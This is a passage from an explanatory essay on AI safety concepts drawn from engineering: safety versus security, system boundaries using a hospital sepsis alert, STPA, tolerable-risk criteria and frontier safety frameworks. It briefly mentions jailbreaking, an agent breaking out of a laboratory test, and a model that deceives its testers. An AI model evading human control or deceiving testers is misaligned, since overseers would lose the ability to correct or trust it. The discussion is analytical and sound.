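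Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples range from monopolies, job losses and eroded privacy to war. On one much-debated reading of 1914, Europe's railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a world war. AI might create similar pressure by weakening nuclear deterrence. If it made missile submarines easy to find, a government that feared losing its own might strike first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a risk would stay much the same if any one person had behaved differently. If so, its cause is largely structural.

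They also applied the idea to the Tempe crash. In their account, the car had detected the woman early enough, but engineers had switched off emergency braking because sudden stops would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit. The NTSB's timeline, published nine months later, makes this account look too simple. The software detected something in time, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Commercial pressure may explain why engineers accepted a weak system on a public road, but the software's flaws are needed to explain why the car failed to slow down for her. The crash was an accident with structural causes, and the three headings work better as questions to ask about one event than as categories for sorting events.

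Negligence is also hard to classify. Commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed disasters caused by carelessness somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling a failure an accident does not excuse whoever deployed the technology or product. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents, and they still blame Boeing. He agreed that in other situations the word does suggest that nobody is to blame.

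The word "misuse" causes confusion between the two fields. A car engineer who tests for misuse is thinking of a distracted or mistaken driver, while an AI policy expert usually means use by a criminal or terrorist. The table compares the two ways of sorting causes and leaves out harm that a weapon is meant to do.

| Cause | Example | Car standard | Usual heading in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something deviates from its design | A brake controller fails | ISO 26262 | Accident |
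| The design is not good enough | Software loses track of a woman with a bicycle | ISO 21448 | Accident |
| A user is careless or mistaken | A driver watches television | ISO 21448, partly ISO 26262 | Accident, if anything |
| A user defeats a safeguard | A driver fits a fake hand to the wheel | None of the three | Unclear: deliberate, but not malicious |
| An attacker tampers with the system | A hacker alters the steering software | ISO/SAE 21434 | Misuse, or a matter for AI security |
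| Someone uses a sound system to do harm | A driver rams a crowd | None of the three | Misuse |
| Many people use sound systems normally | Passengers leave trains for robotaxis | None of the three | Structural |

If a chatbot simply answers a novice's questions about a pathogen, the novice is more like the driver who rams a crowd than the hacker, because he misuses the system without attacking it. Frontier safety frameworks treat such misuse as a central danger, while the car standards leave it out. This difference makes sense because a carmaker can do little about a murderous driver, and the police and the courts deal with him. An AI developer can train its model to refuse and can watch for suspicious requests, so it is reasonable to count the novice's success as a failure of the developer's safeguards.

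### Safety and security

English distinguishes safety from security, but Chinese engineers generally use one word, *anquan*, for both. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), argues that this hides a difference that matters in engineering. He uses a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety is about the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings do to the system. A car that fails to detect pedestrians is unsafe even if no hacker can get into it, and a car that thieves can unlock by radio is insecure even if it never hurts anyone. In Chinese, both cars have an *anquan* problem, and the British AI institute's name change from "Safety" to "Security" doesn't show in translation.

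Zhao argues for keeping safety and security apart because engineers approach them differently. Safety engineers look for hazards, count failures and calculate how often a dangerous event will occur, as in the example of one death in 800 years. Such calculations are unreliable for attacks because a hacker, unlike a worn brake, chooses when to act, learns from failed attempts and may use the same weakness on thousands of cars at once. Security engineers therefore list possible attackers, map their routes into the system and hire people to try breaking in. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they rate how feasible an attack is, whereas a safety engineer would look for a failure rate.

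He illustrates the danger of confusing safety and security with the example of a self-driving car whose developer claims to have dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how readily the car reacts to what it detects, so the developer's claim no longer holds. He warns that if the review papers describe this as just another *anquan* problem, reviewers may only ask whether the list of hazards was complete and forget to ask who could tamper with an update. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word for guarding people and buildings, for security.

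The example is invented, and Zhao doesn't show that Chinese reviewers have made this mistake. He accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference. German also has a single word for safety and security, *Sicherheit*, yet German carmakers work with separate standards for each. A shared word probably slows work down and causes some misunderstandings, but it doesn't stop competent engineers from seeing the distinction.

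The case for joining safety and security begins with the fact that attacks can create hazards. If a hacker disables a train's brakes, the passengers are in the same danger as if the brakes had worn out. Braun and colleagues observe that this risk comes from the attacker rather than the system, but they still hold developers responsible for protecting people from it, and they say safety engineering must account for malicious action. Safety measures can also weaken security. Zhao points out that emergency maintenance passwords, remote diagnosis and software updates all help to keep a machine safe, but each gives an attacker another way in. A safety team working alone might add such a feature without noticing the security risk.

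These arguments are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Zhao favours an approach by the researchers Johnson and Kelly, in which safety and security teams keep their own methods and exchange findings at agreed points. The car standards already partly reflect this approach. The second edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity, and ISO/SAE 21434 requires its users to consult the part of ISO 26262 on hazard analysis.

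Safety and security are harder to separate for AI models, partly because the meaning of safety is less settled. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reports general agreement that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking, data theft and poisoned training data, but much less agreement about AI safety. Jailbreaking, the practice of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, falls under both. It is an attack on the model, but if the model then explains how to make a weapon, it is people elsewhere who get hurt. A security team that only guards the model against theft would miss this danger, and so would a safety team that only tests how the model responds to honest users.

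## Where the system ends: the model, its users or the whole organisation

Hundreds of American hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the estimate is high. An engineer can test the software alone by comparing its scores with past patients' records. But whether it saves anyone also depends on the laboratory that supplies the blood results, the nurse who sees the alert and the doctor who decides on treatment. Anyone who analyses its safety therefore has to choose a system boundary, which separates what they examine from what they take as given.

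Much AI safety research treats the system as the model and its developer's safeguards. Researchers who call their approach sociotechnical treat a technology, its users and the organisations and rules around it as one system.

### The sociotechnical position

Lazar and Nelson (2023) took this position in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in the months before the Bletchley summit. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is the former White House official who later replied to Albergotti. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the present or future dangers of advanced AI. They also pointed out that large companies were cutting the teams that handled harms from existing products while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics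 in Society, which co-hosted a Stanford workshop on the subject, Lazar said afterwards that the best hope was to combine technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe looked for evidence in real failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they took three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot and matched each with events outside the laboratory:

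- Harm while a system is still learning. One of their cases is the Tempe crash. Uber's managers could check afterwards how the cars' operators had behaved, but they rarely did so.
- Unwanted side effects. Netflix released viewing records so that outsiders could compete to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. This was not an oversight like the robot's broken vase, because the company benefited from the same release that exposed its customers.
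- Goals that are too expensive to check often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM system for recommending treatments. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system relied on guidelines and journal articles. The project ended without any doctor confident enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. That goes too far for Tempe, where the software kept losing track of the woman. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of that crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Three hand-picked cases also can't show how common organisational causes are. Still, no test of the car's software would have revealed that managers were neglecting their checks.

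Dobbe takes his remedy from system safety, a school of engineering shaped by Nancy Leveson of MIT. He applied her lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One lesson is that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. Another is that operators' errors are a product of their working conditions. Developers should therefore look for hazards in the whole system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the same standpoint.

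The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the point about components with the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the sensitive sensors on them produced a false signal, as sensors of this type normally do. The software requirements did not mention this, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground, although no part had broken.

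### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned the sociotechnical position into a plan for testing systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They worked at Google DeepMind and, like Dobbe, built on Leveson's ideas. They sort tests into three layers, which misinformation can illustrate:

- Capability: what the system and its technical parts do in isolation. A tester can ask a model questions with known answers and count the factual errors.
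- Human interaction: what happens when people use the system. A tester can show volunteers a false story as text or as video and compare how many believe it. One set of experiments found that people believed the video more readily.
- Systemic impact: what the system does to society, the economy or the natural environment once many people use it. A researcher can measure whether trust in public media changes as use of the system spreads.

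Testing only one layer can give misleading results. A chatbot that makes many factual errors may deceive few people if the application labels its output clearly. An effect too small to notice in any single user may matter once millions of people use the system. Weidinger and colleagues would run all three kinds of test side by side, without ranking the layers.

In practice, developers mostly test capabilities. Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. Such tests are rare partly because they are difficult. Public trust in a country's media depends on much besides chatbots, and some effects appear only after a system is in wide use. A developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model can count its factual errors but can't wait for years of survey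 data.

### Hazard analysis of a sepsis alert

Leveson's method for analysing a whole system is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Older methods break a machine into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the probabilities. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. It examines who or what can act on a dangerous process, and whether they have the information to act well. The sepsis alert can illustrate STPA's four steps. Epic Systems, which makes medical record software, supplies the alert to hospitals and released a first version in 2018 and a second in 2022.

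The analyst begins by listing losses, which can involve anything the people concerned value and are unwilling to lose. This is broader than harm in Guide 51, since it can include damage to a company's reputation or the failure of a mission. For the alert, the losses might include a patient dying of sepsis and a patient suffering from unnecessary treatment. The analyst then draws the system boundary and names the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as a patient with sepsis going without timely treatment. A case missed by the model is only one possible cause of that hazard, and an analyst who starts there may overlook the others.

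The second step is a diagram of the control structure, in which commands run downwards and information runs upwards. The patient is at the bottom, and the doctor above orders antibiotics. The patient's pulse, temperature and blood results reach the doctor either directly or through the model's score, which counts as information because the software has no authority over the doctor. Above the doctor, the hospital's managers decide which score triggers an alert, who receives it and how long staff may mute it. The diagram can already show a gap, for example if managers set the threshold but never find out how many alerts are false.

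In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways and say there are no others. The table applies them to two commands.

| How a command can be dangerous | A doctor orders antibiotics | Staff mute the alerts for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the situation requires it | Sepsis goes untreated | Repeated false alarms distract the ward |
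| Somebody gives it when it does harm | A patient without an infection receives the drug | The alert was right, and staff mute it |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The drug arrives hours after sepsis begins | Staff have already learnt to ignore alerts |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The course ends before the infection does | Sepsis begins while the mute is still on |

The fourth step is to look for causes. A doctor may fail to order antibiotics because the alert never appeared, because it went to somebody else, or because the doctor ignored it. The analyst also asks why a correct command might have no effect, such as when an order never reaches the pharmacy.

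Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. They developed the method, so they are not neutral judges. STPA assumes the worst conditions without estimating how likely they are. Analysts can therefore use it to list what a hospital should prevent, but not to show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

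### What a test of the model alone would miss

Researchers have studied the sepsis alert unusually closely, and some of the failures they found were in the model itself. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the first version's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

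Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives more of the study's results. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. For every 1,000 stays, this means

70 cases of sepsis × 1/3 ≈ 23 cases found among 180 flagged patients,

or about eight flagged patients for each case found.

Testing the model on stored records was enough to reveal this weakness, but the result of such a test depends on how the testers define sepsis. Epic had defined it using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said the company's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

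Stored records also contain traces of what doctors suspected. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the first version used antibiotics as one of the signs of sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore examined predictions made before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before any treatment or medical test. An alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis can do well in an ordinary test without helping the doctor.

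COVID-19 caused a problem that no earlier test of the model could have revealed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but even correct alerts are disruptive when a ward lacks the staff to act on them.

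Epic's second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But to catch 60% of cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case they caught within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis had no reliable score before it began, because they met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before the laboratory had returned the blood count that the model needs.

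Hospitals often let staff mute alerts for a few hours to spare them repeated alarms. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated the effect using 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they judged the second version of the sepsis model by each patient's highest score, its AUC was 0.86. When they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it was 0.62. When they also assumed that each alert muted later ones for eight hours, it fell to 0.53, although the model had not changed. A false alarm early in a stay can suppress a later, correct alert. Other hospitals may do better, because Tuttle and colleagues tested a version that had not been adapted to local patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested adapted versions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they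 judged each score individually over 12 hours.

Looking beyond the model can also reveal ways to improve care. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that ward staff at Duke University's hospital were tired of alerts, so the team behind another sepsis model sent its alerts to specialist nurses. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis warning also sent a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Across 18 studies in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, though hospitals that introduce alerts may improve other parts of their care at the same time.

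### Safety as a property of the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Its main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that lead people to harmful websites or attachments. The email itself is ordinary and may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write such emails for anybody, including honest marketers.

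Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, belong outside the model. They would still have testers attack models, but mainly to get early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

They limit the argument mostly to misuse and accept some exceptions. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) disagrees with them less than the two titles suggest. It replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that developers need to judge each case.

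The phishing example is also less convincing for AI agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that writes one email has very little information about the rest of the fraud. An agent that builds the fake website, sends the emails and collects the passwords carries out nearly all of the fraud, so its developer can reasonably train it to refuse.

Some dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use for the model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on these dangers "upstream" safety. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" because it assesses a system in a specific use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Upstream work examines whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever product it ends up in. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor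 requests or suspend accounts, so the harm depends largely on what the model itself can do. If an agent breaks out of a laboratory test, there is no customer, such as a hospital, to include in the analysis.

Even then, the system includes more than the model. A thief reaches the weights through a company's computers and staff. An agent that gets out of a test has also got past the laboratory's precautions. A thorough analysis would include the people who guard the weights, the engineers who connect test machines to a network and the managers who can stop a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context still applies to these dangers, but the relevant context is the developer's organisation.

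### Choosing and declaring a boundary

Critics of wide boundaries can object that the analysis will never end. The alert depends on the nurses, their workload on the rota, and the rota on the hospital's budget and perhaps on national politics. If all these people belong to the system, it may also be hard to hold any of them responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy". They suspect that people like to treat safety as a property of models partly because this would make it clear who is liable.

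Engineers reply that the analyst chooses the boundary and must declare and justify it. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts of a system over which its designers have some control. The engineers of a nuclear power station, for example, can't control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a city, so they leave the wind outside the boundary and treat the release of the material as the hazard. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than about seven to ten broad hazards to keep the work manageable, and they tell analysts to record any losses they exclude. Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* likewise says the boundary should explicitly mark where the system's responsibilities end. A safety case, which is always tied to a stated use and setting, also needs a declared boundary.

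STPA can also make responsibility clearer, because the analyst writes down what each controller in the diagram has to do. For the sepsis alert, managers might have to check how many alerts are false, and doctors might have to examine a flagged patient within a set time. If something goes wrong, an investigator has specific duties to check, although the list does not settle who pays compensation.

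Leveson and Thomas's rule about control works less well when several organisations share a system. Epic controls the design of its proprietary model, while a hospital controls the wards where staff use it. Each can draw a defensible boundary that leaves out how the model performs on that hospital's patients. This gap occurs in practice, since hospitals commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study. A similar gap can open when a company supplies a military decision support system and officers act on its recommendations. To close such gaps, the supplier and the user have to compare their boundaries and agree who will examine what both have left out.

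## How much risk is tolerable and who may accept it

To decide whether to switch on a sepsis alert, a hospital has to identify how the alert might hurt patients and also decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. Guide 51 bases the second decision on the values of society, but it gives no number and does not say who may decide on society's behalf. Nuclear engineers faced both problems decades ago, and critics of AI companies now cite their answers.

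### Starr's limits for nuclear power

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power, started from the risks that people already put up with. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he argued that society had found by trial and error a balance between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes, so accident statistics should show where that balance lies. According to the summary of his results in *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), people seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones, and the risk they accepted seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit.

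Neither result held up well. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own data, risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so they were not separated by a constant factor of 1,000. The involuntary curve was also based on only three activities. Starr had attached caveats to his figures, but people who cited him often left them out. Otway and Cohen also point out that people made these choices with imperfect information. Accident records show the risks people endured, which may differ from the risks they would have agreed to.

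In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), Starr proposed explicit limits. He set the upper bound at a 10⁻⁴ chance of death per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which he considered equivalent to the risks of routine living that people normally accept. He wanted designers to aim for 10⁻⁸ a year. (The paper's abstract also gives this target as 0.1 deaths per million, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million.) He left the wide gap between the two figures to allow for engineers' mistakes, because they can only estimate a power station's risk from its design.

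*An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) suggests that the factor of 10,000 between Starr's goal of 10⁻⁸ and his limit of 10⁻⁴ might cancel the benefit of having numbers at all. A committee that advised the American nuclear regulator proposed a much narrower gap for early deaths, with a goal of one in a million and a limit of five in a million.

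Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus. Proposals often differed by orders of magnitude although their justifications were equally plausible. Proposed limits on reactor core melting ranged from 5 in 10 million to 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor per year. Estimates for the reactors then in operation were between 4 and 8 in 10,000, so the same reactors met some criteria and failed others.

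In 1986 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or NRC, chose a relative limit. The risk of fatal cancer for people near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. About 2 in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the limit is roughly

2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 in a million per year,

which lies between Starr's two figures.

### One person's risk and everybody's

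A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people may die at once. Engineers therefore distinguish individual risk, the yearly probability that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant, and small accidents kill one of them a year on average. Each resident's risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year. That risk and the average number of deaths would be the same if, instead of small accidents, the plant had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that killed all the residents. The societal risk would be higher, because small accidents could not kill so many people at once.

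Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the distinction to Starr, who based it on how a society adds up harm. On his individual scale, each further day of disability counts as more harm than the one before, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On the societal scale, harm is proportional to the total disability expected. Starr associated heavy use of the societal scale with autocracies and armies, and thought democracies mixed the two scales.

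Individual limits suit a power station because its neighbours bear most of the risk. They work badly for a product that can affect a whole country. Among 340 million Americans, Starr's upper bound of 10⁻⁴ would permit

340,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 34,000 deaths a year.

No government would knowingly approve an AI model on those terms, so a limit for AI would also need to cover total deaths and the size of the worst event.

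According to Khlaaf and West, Starr held that a technologist's role in a democracy is to measure a risk, while a public body decides whether to accept it. He saw experts making that decision as a sign of autocracy. The public body has to consider how people perceive a risk as well as how large it is. Starr also thought that people living near a nuclear plant should receive compensation, and that the operator should count this as a cost of running the plant.

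Khlaaf and West say that the United States set its safety limits largely through broad democratic deliberation, but the nuclear case only partly fits that description. In 1979 the regulator's advisory committee recommended numerical goals and suggested asking Congress for its views. Reactor makers, laboratories, universities and public interest groups then sent in proposals, and Starr made his while working at the electricity industry's research institute. The commissioners who adopted the goals seven years later were unelected political appointees, but they decided as a public body, and the industry could only propose limits.

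Braun and colleagues note that the public may not accept a system even if it meets its risk criterion, because people also care about how useful it is and who makes the decisions. They prefer "tolerable" to "acceptable" for this reason.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In British practice, some risks are too high whatever it would cost to reduce them. Below that limit, an operator must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting every further measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive has used an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the upper limit for members of the public, the same figure as Starr's, and 1 in a million as the level below which it generally seeks no further reduction.

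Suppose ten people work in a factory and each has a 5 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident. A new guard would halve that risk for 20 years. It would prevent

10 × 2.5/100,000 × 20 = 0.005 deaths.

If the guard costs £500, that works out at £100,000 for each death prevented, which is cheap enough that the factory has to fit it. If the same improvement required rebuilding the plant for £5 million, it would cost £1 billion for each death prevented, and the factory could reasonably refuse.

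EDF Energy lists ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) as a design objective for a British reactor and applies it to every possible source of radioactive release, from the core to the waste tanks. Braun and colleagues report that it is also central to Britain's defence safety standard. The principle sets no fixed level at which risk reduction can stop, so the result depends heavily on how an operator values a life and on whether a regulator checks the calculations.

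### From a tolerable risk to a test

The four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 turn a tolerable risk into a requirement for a particular piece of equipment. Khlaaf and West set out the levels for a safety function that acts only when something goes wrong:

| Level | How often it may fail when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
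| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Take an emergency valve that has to open twice a year. When it fails, the most exposed worker dies one time in ten. Suppose that society tolerates a risk to this worker of 10⁻⁴ a year, and let p be the probability that the valve fails when needed. Then

2 × p × 1/10 ≤ 1/10,000, so p ≤ 5/10,000.

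The valve may fail at most 5 times in 10,000, which falls within level 3. (IEC 61508 uses this scale for functions that have to act no more than about once a year and an hourly failure rate for busier ones, so a strict assessor might grade the valve differently.)

An engineer also has to show that the valve is this good. If it failed exactly 5 times in 10,000, the probability that n independent tests would all succeed is

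(1 − 0.0005)ⁿ,

which drops to 5% when n is about 6,000. A run of 6,000 tests without a failure therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. One failure along the way raises the number to about 9,500. Real emergencies would take 3,000 years to provide 6,000 trials, so engineers test the valve artificially or calculate its reliability from the failure records of its parts.

Now suppose that an AI component decides when to open the valve, and that it is right 90% of the time. It fails 1 time in 10, which is

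0.1 ÷ 0.0005 = 200 times the limit,

and the worker's risk of death rises to 2% a year. Four such components, any one of which could open the valve, would all fail together only 1 time in 10,000 if their errors were independent. That would meet the limit. But models trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, so an engineer could not simply multiply the probabilities.

Some people would avoid this arithmetic by requiring only that an AI system do as well as an average person. Khlaaf and West reject that standard for safety-critical uses because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison still matters to a hospital or an army choosing between a machine and a tired person, but it is not enough, because a system that causes fewer accidents overall may still behave unacceptably in particular conditions. Braun and colleagues report that Koopman and Widen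 call this a "risk subsidy".

### How AI companies set their thresholds

Engineers in the valve example start from a tolerable number of deaths and work back to the equipment, whereas frontier safety frameworks start from what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "high" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of such harm, but doesn't specify what probability would be low enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision after hearing from an internal advisory group.

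Khlaaf and West found the same gap in other frameworks in 2025. They object that companies give assurances that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining those words or saying how much risk they allow. OpenAI's definition of severe harm partly addresses the missing definition, but it does not state what probability of such harm is acceptable. Khlaaf and West also criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case to set a target, since engineers use one to show that a system meets an existing target. This criticism is part of a wider dispute over the term.

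Capability thresholds also lack an equivalent of ALARP. If a model falls just short of a threshold, that part of the framework requires no further safeguards, even cheap ones. A company may add them anyway, but it has not promised to.

There is a practical reason for working with capabilities. The expected number of deaths from the misuse of a model would be

attempts per year × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × chance that it then succeeds × deaths per success.

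A developer can test how often its safeguards fail and, less directly, how much its model helps someone trying to make a weapon. It has very little evidence about how many people will try or how many of them would succeed.

### The dispute over who decides

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. When a company decides how much risk of mass death is tolerable, the same experts measure the risk and accept it, which Starr warned against. The company also profits from the product. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to debate limits for AI, including how many deaths a society accepts and in which settings. They concede that this can take years or decades.

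Their charge that "AI safety" proponents use talk of an arms race and extinction to speed up the military adoption of AI is too broad. Many researchers who fear extinction want to slow AI development down. Official American guidance also lets companies decide how much risk to tolerate, so they did not simply seize that decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, advises developers to stop work when catastrophic risks are present until they can manage them, but leaves it to the developer to judge when that is. Barrett and colleagues, whose guide builds on the agency's voluntary framework, tell each developer to determine and document its own tolerance for risk.

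A developer could reply that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a numerical limit would be a false precision. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, though a milder one. One proposed limit on core melts rested on two serious accidents in 440 reactor years:

2 ÷ 440 ≈ 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor per year.

They could also build an estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. AI developers have no comparable records for a model that deceives its testers, and human attackers adapt to whatever safeguards they meet.

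The reply is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but it does not show that the company should choose the limit. A public body could set one and require developers to use cautious assumptions. Suppose it tolerated one successful attack in 10,000 years, and suppose that 100 people a year tried and that 1% of those who got past the safeguards succeeded. The safeguards could then fail in at most

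1/10,000 ÷ (100 × 1/100) = 1 in 10,000 attempts.

By the same reasoning as for the valve, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success to support that claim. The assumed figures might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but outsiders could see and debate them. For loss of control, even this rough calculation may be impossible, because nobody knows what would count as an independent attempt. A capability threshold may then be the best available tool, although a public body could still choose the threshold.

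Developers can also say, more fairly, that no legislature has given them a limit to meet. Recent laws have changed this only in part. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires each developer to define and justify its own criteria for accepting a risk, mainly as levels of capability. The regulator can challenge the developer's reasoning, but neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability.

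California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to setting a numerical limit. As enacted, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not what probability of it is acceptable. The law requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds and to follow it. They may change the thresholds if they publish the revised framework and their reasons within 30 days.

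## What counts as evidence that a system is safe

Once a public body or a company has set a limit on risk, somebody has to show that a system stays within it. Safety engineers present the evidence for this in a safety case. AI companies now use the terms "safety case" and "red-teaming" for a different kind of evidence, and Khlaaf and West accuse them of changing what both terms mean.

### How engineers build a safety case

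The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Companies had shown that a plant was safe by obeying fixed design rules. The accidents cast doubt on this practice because a company could follow every rule without assessing the safety of the plant as a whole.

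Suppose an army wants software that translates intercepted Arabic text messages for its intelligence analysts. The work would go roughly like this:

1. State the use and the setting. The software will translate messages in one dialect, and trained analysts will read the translations before anyone acts on them.
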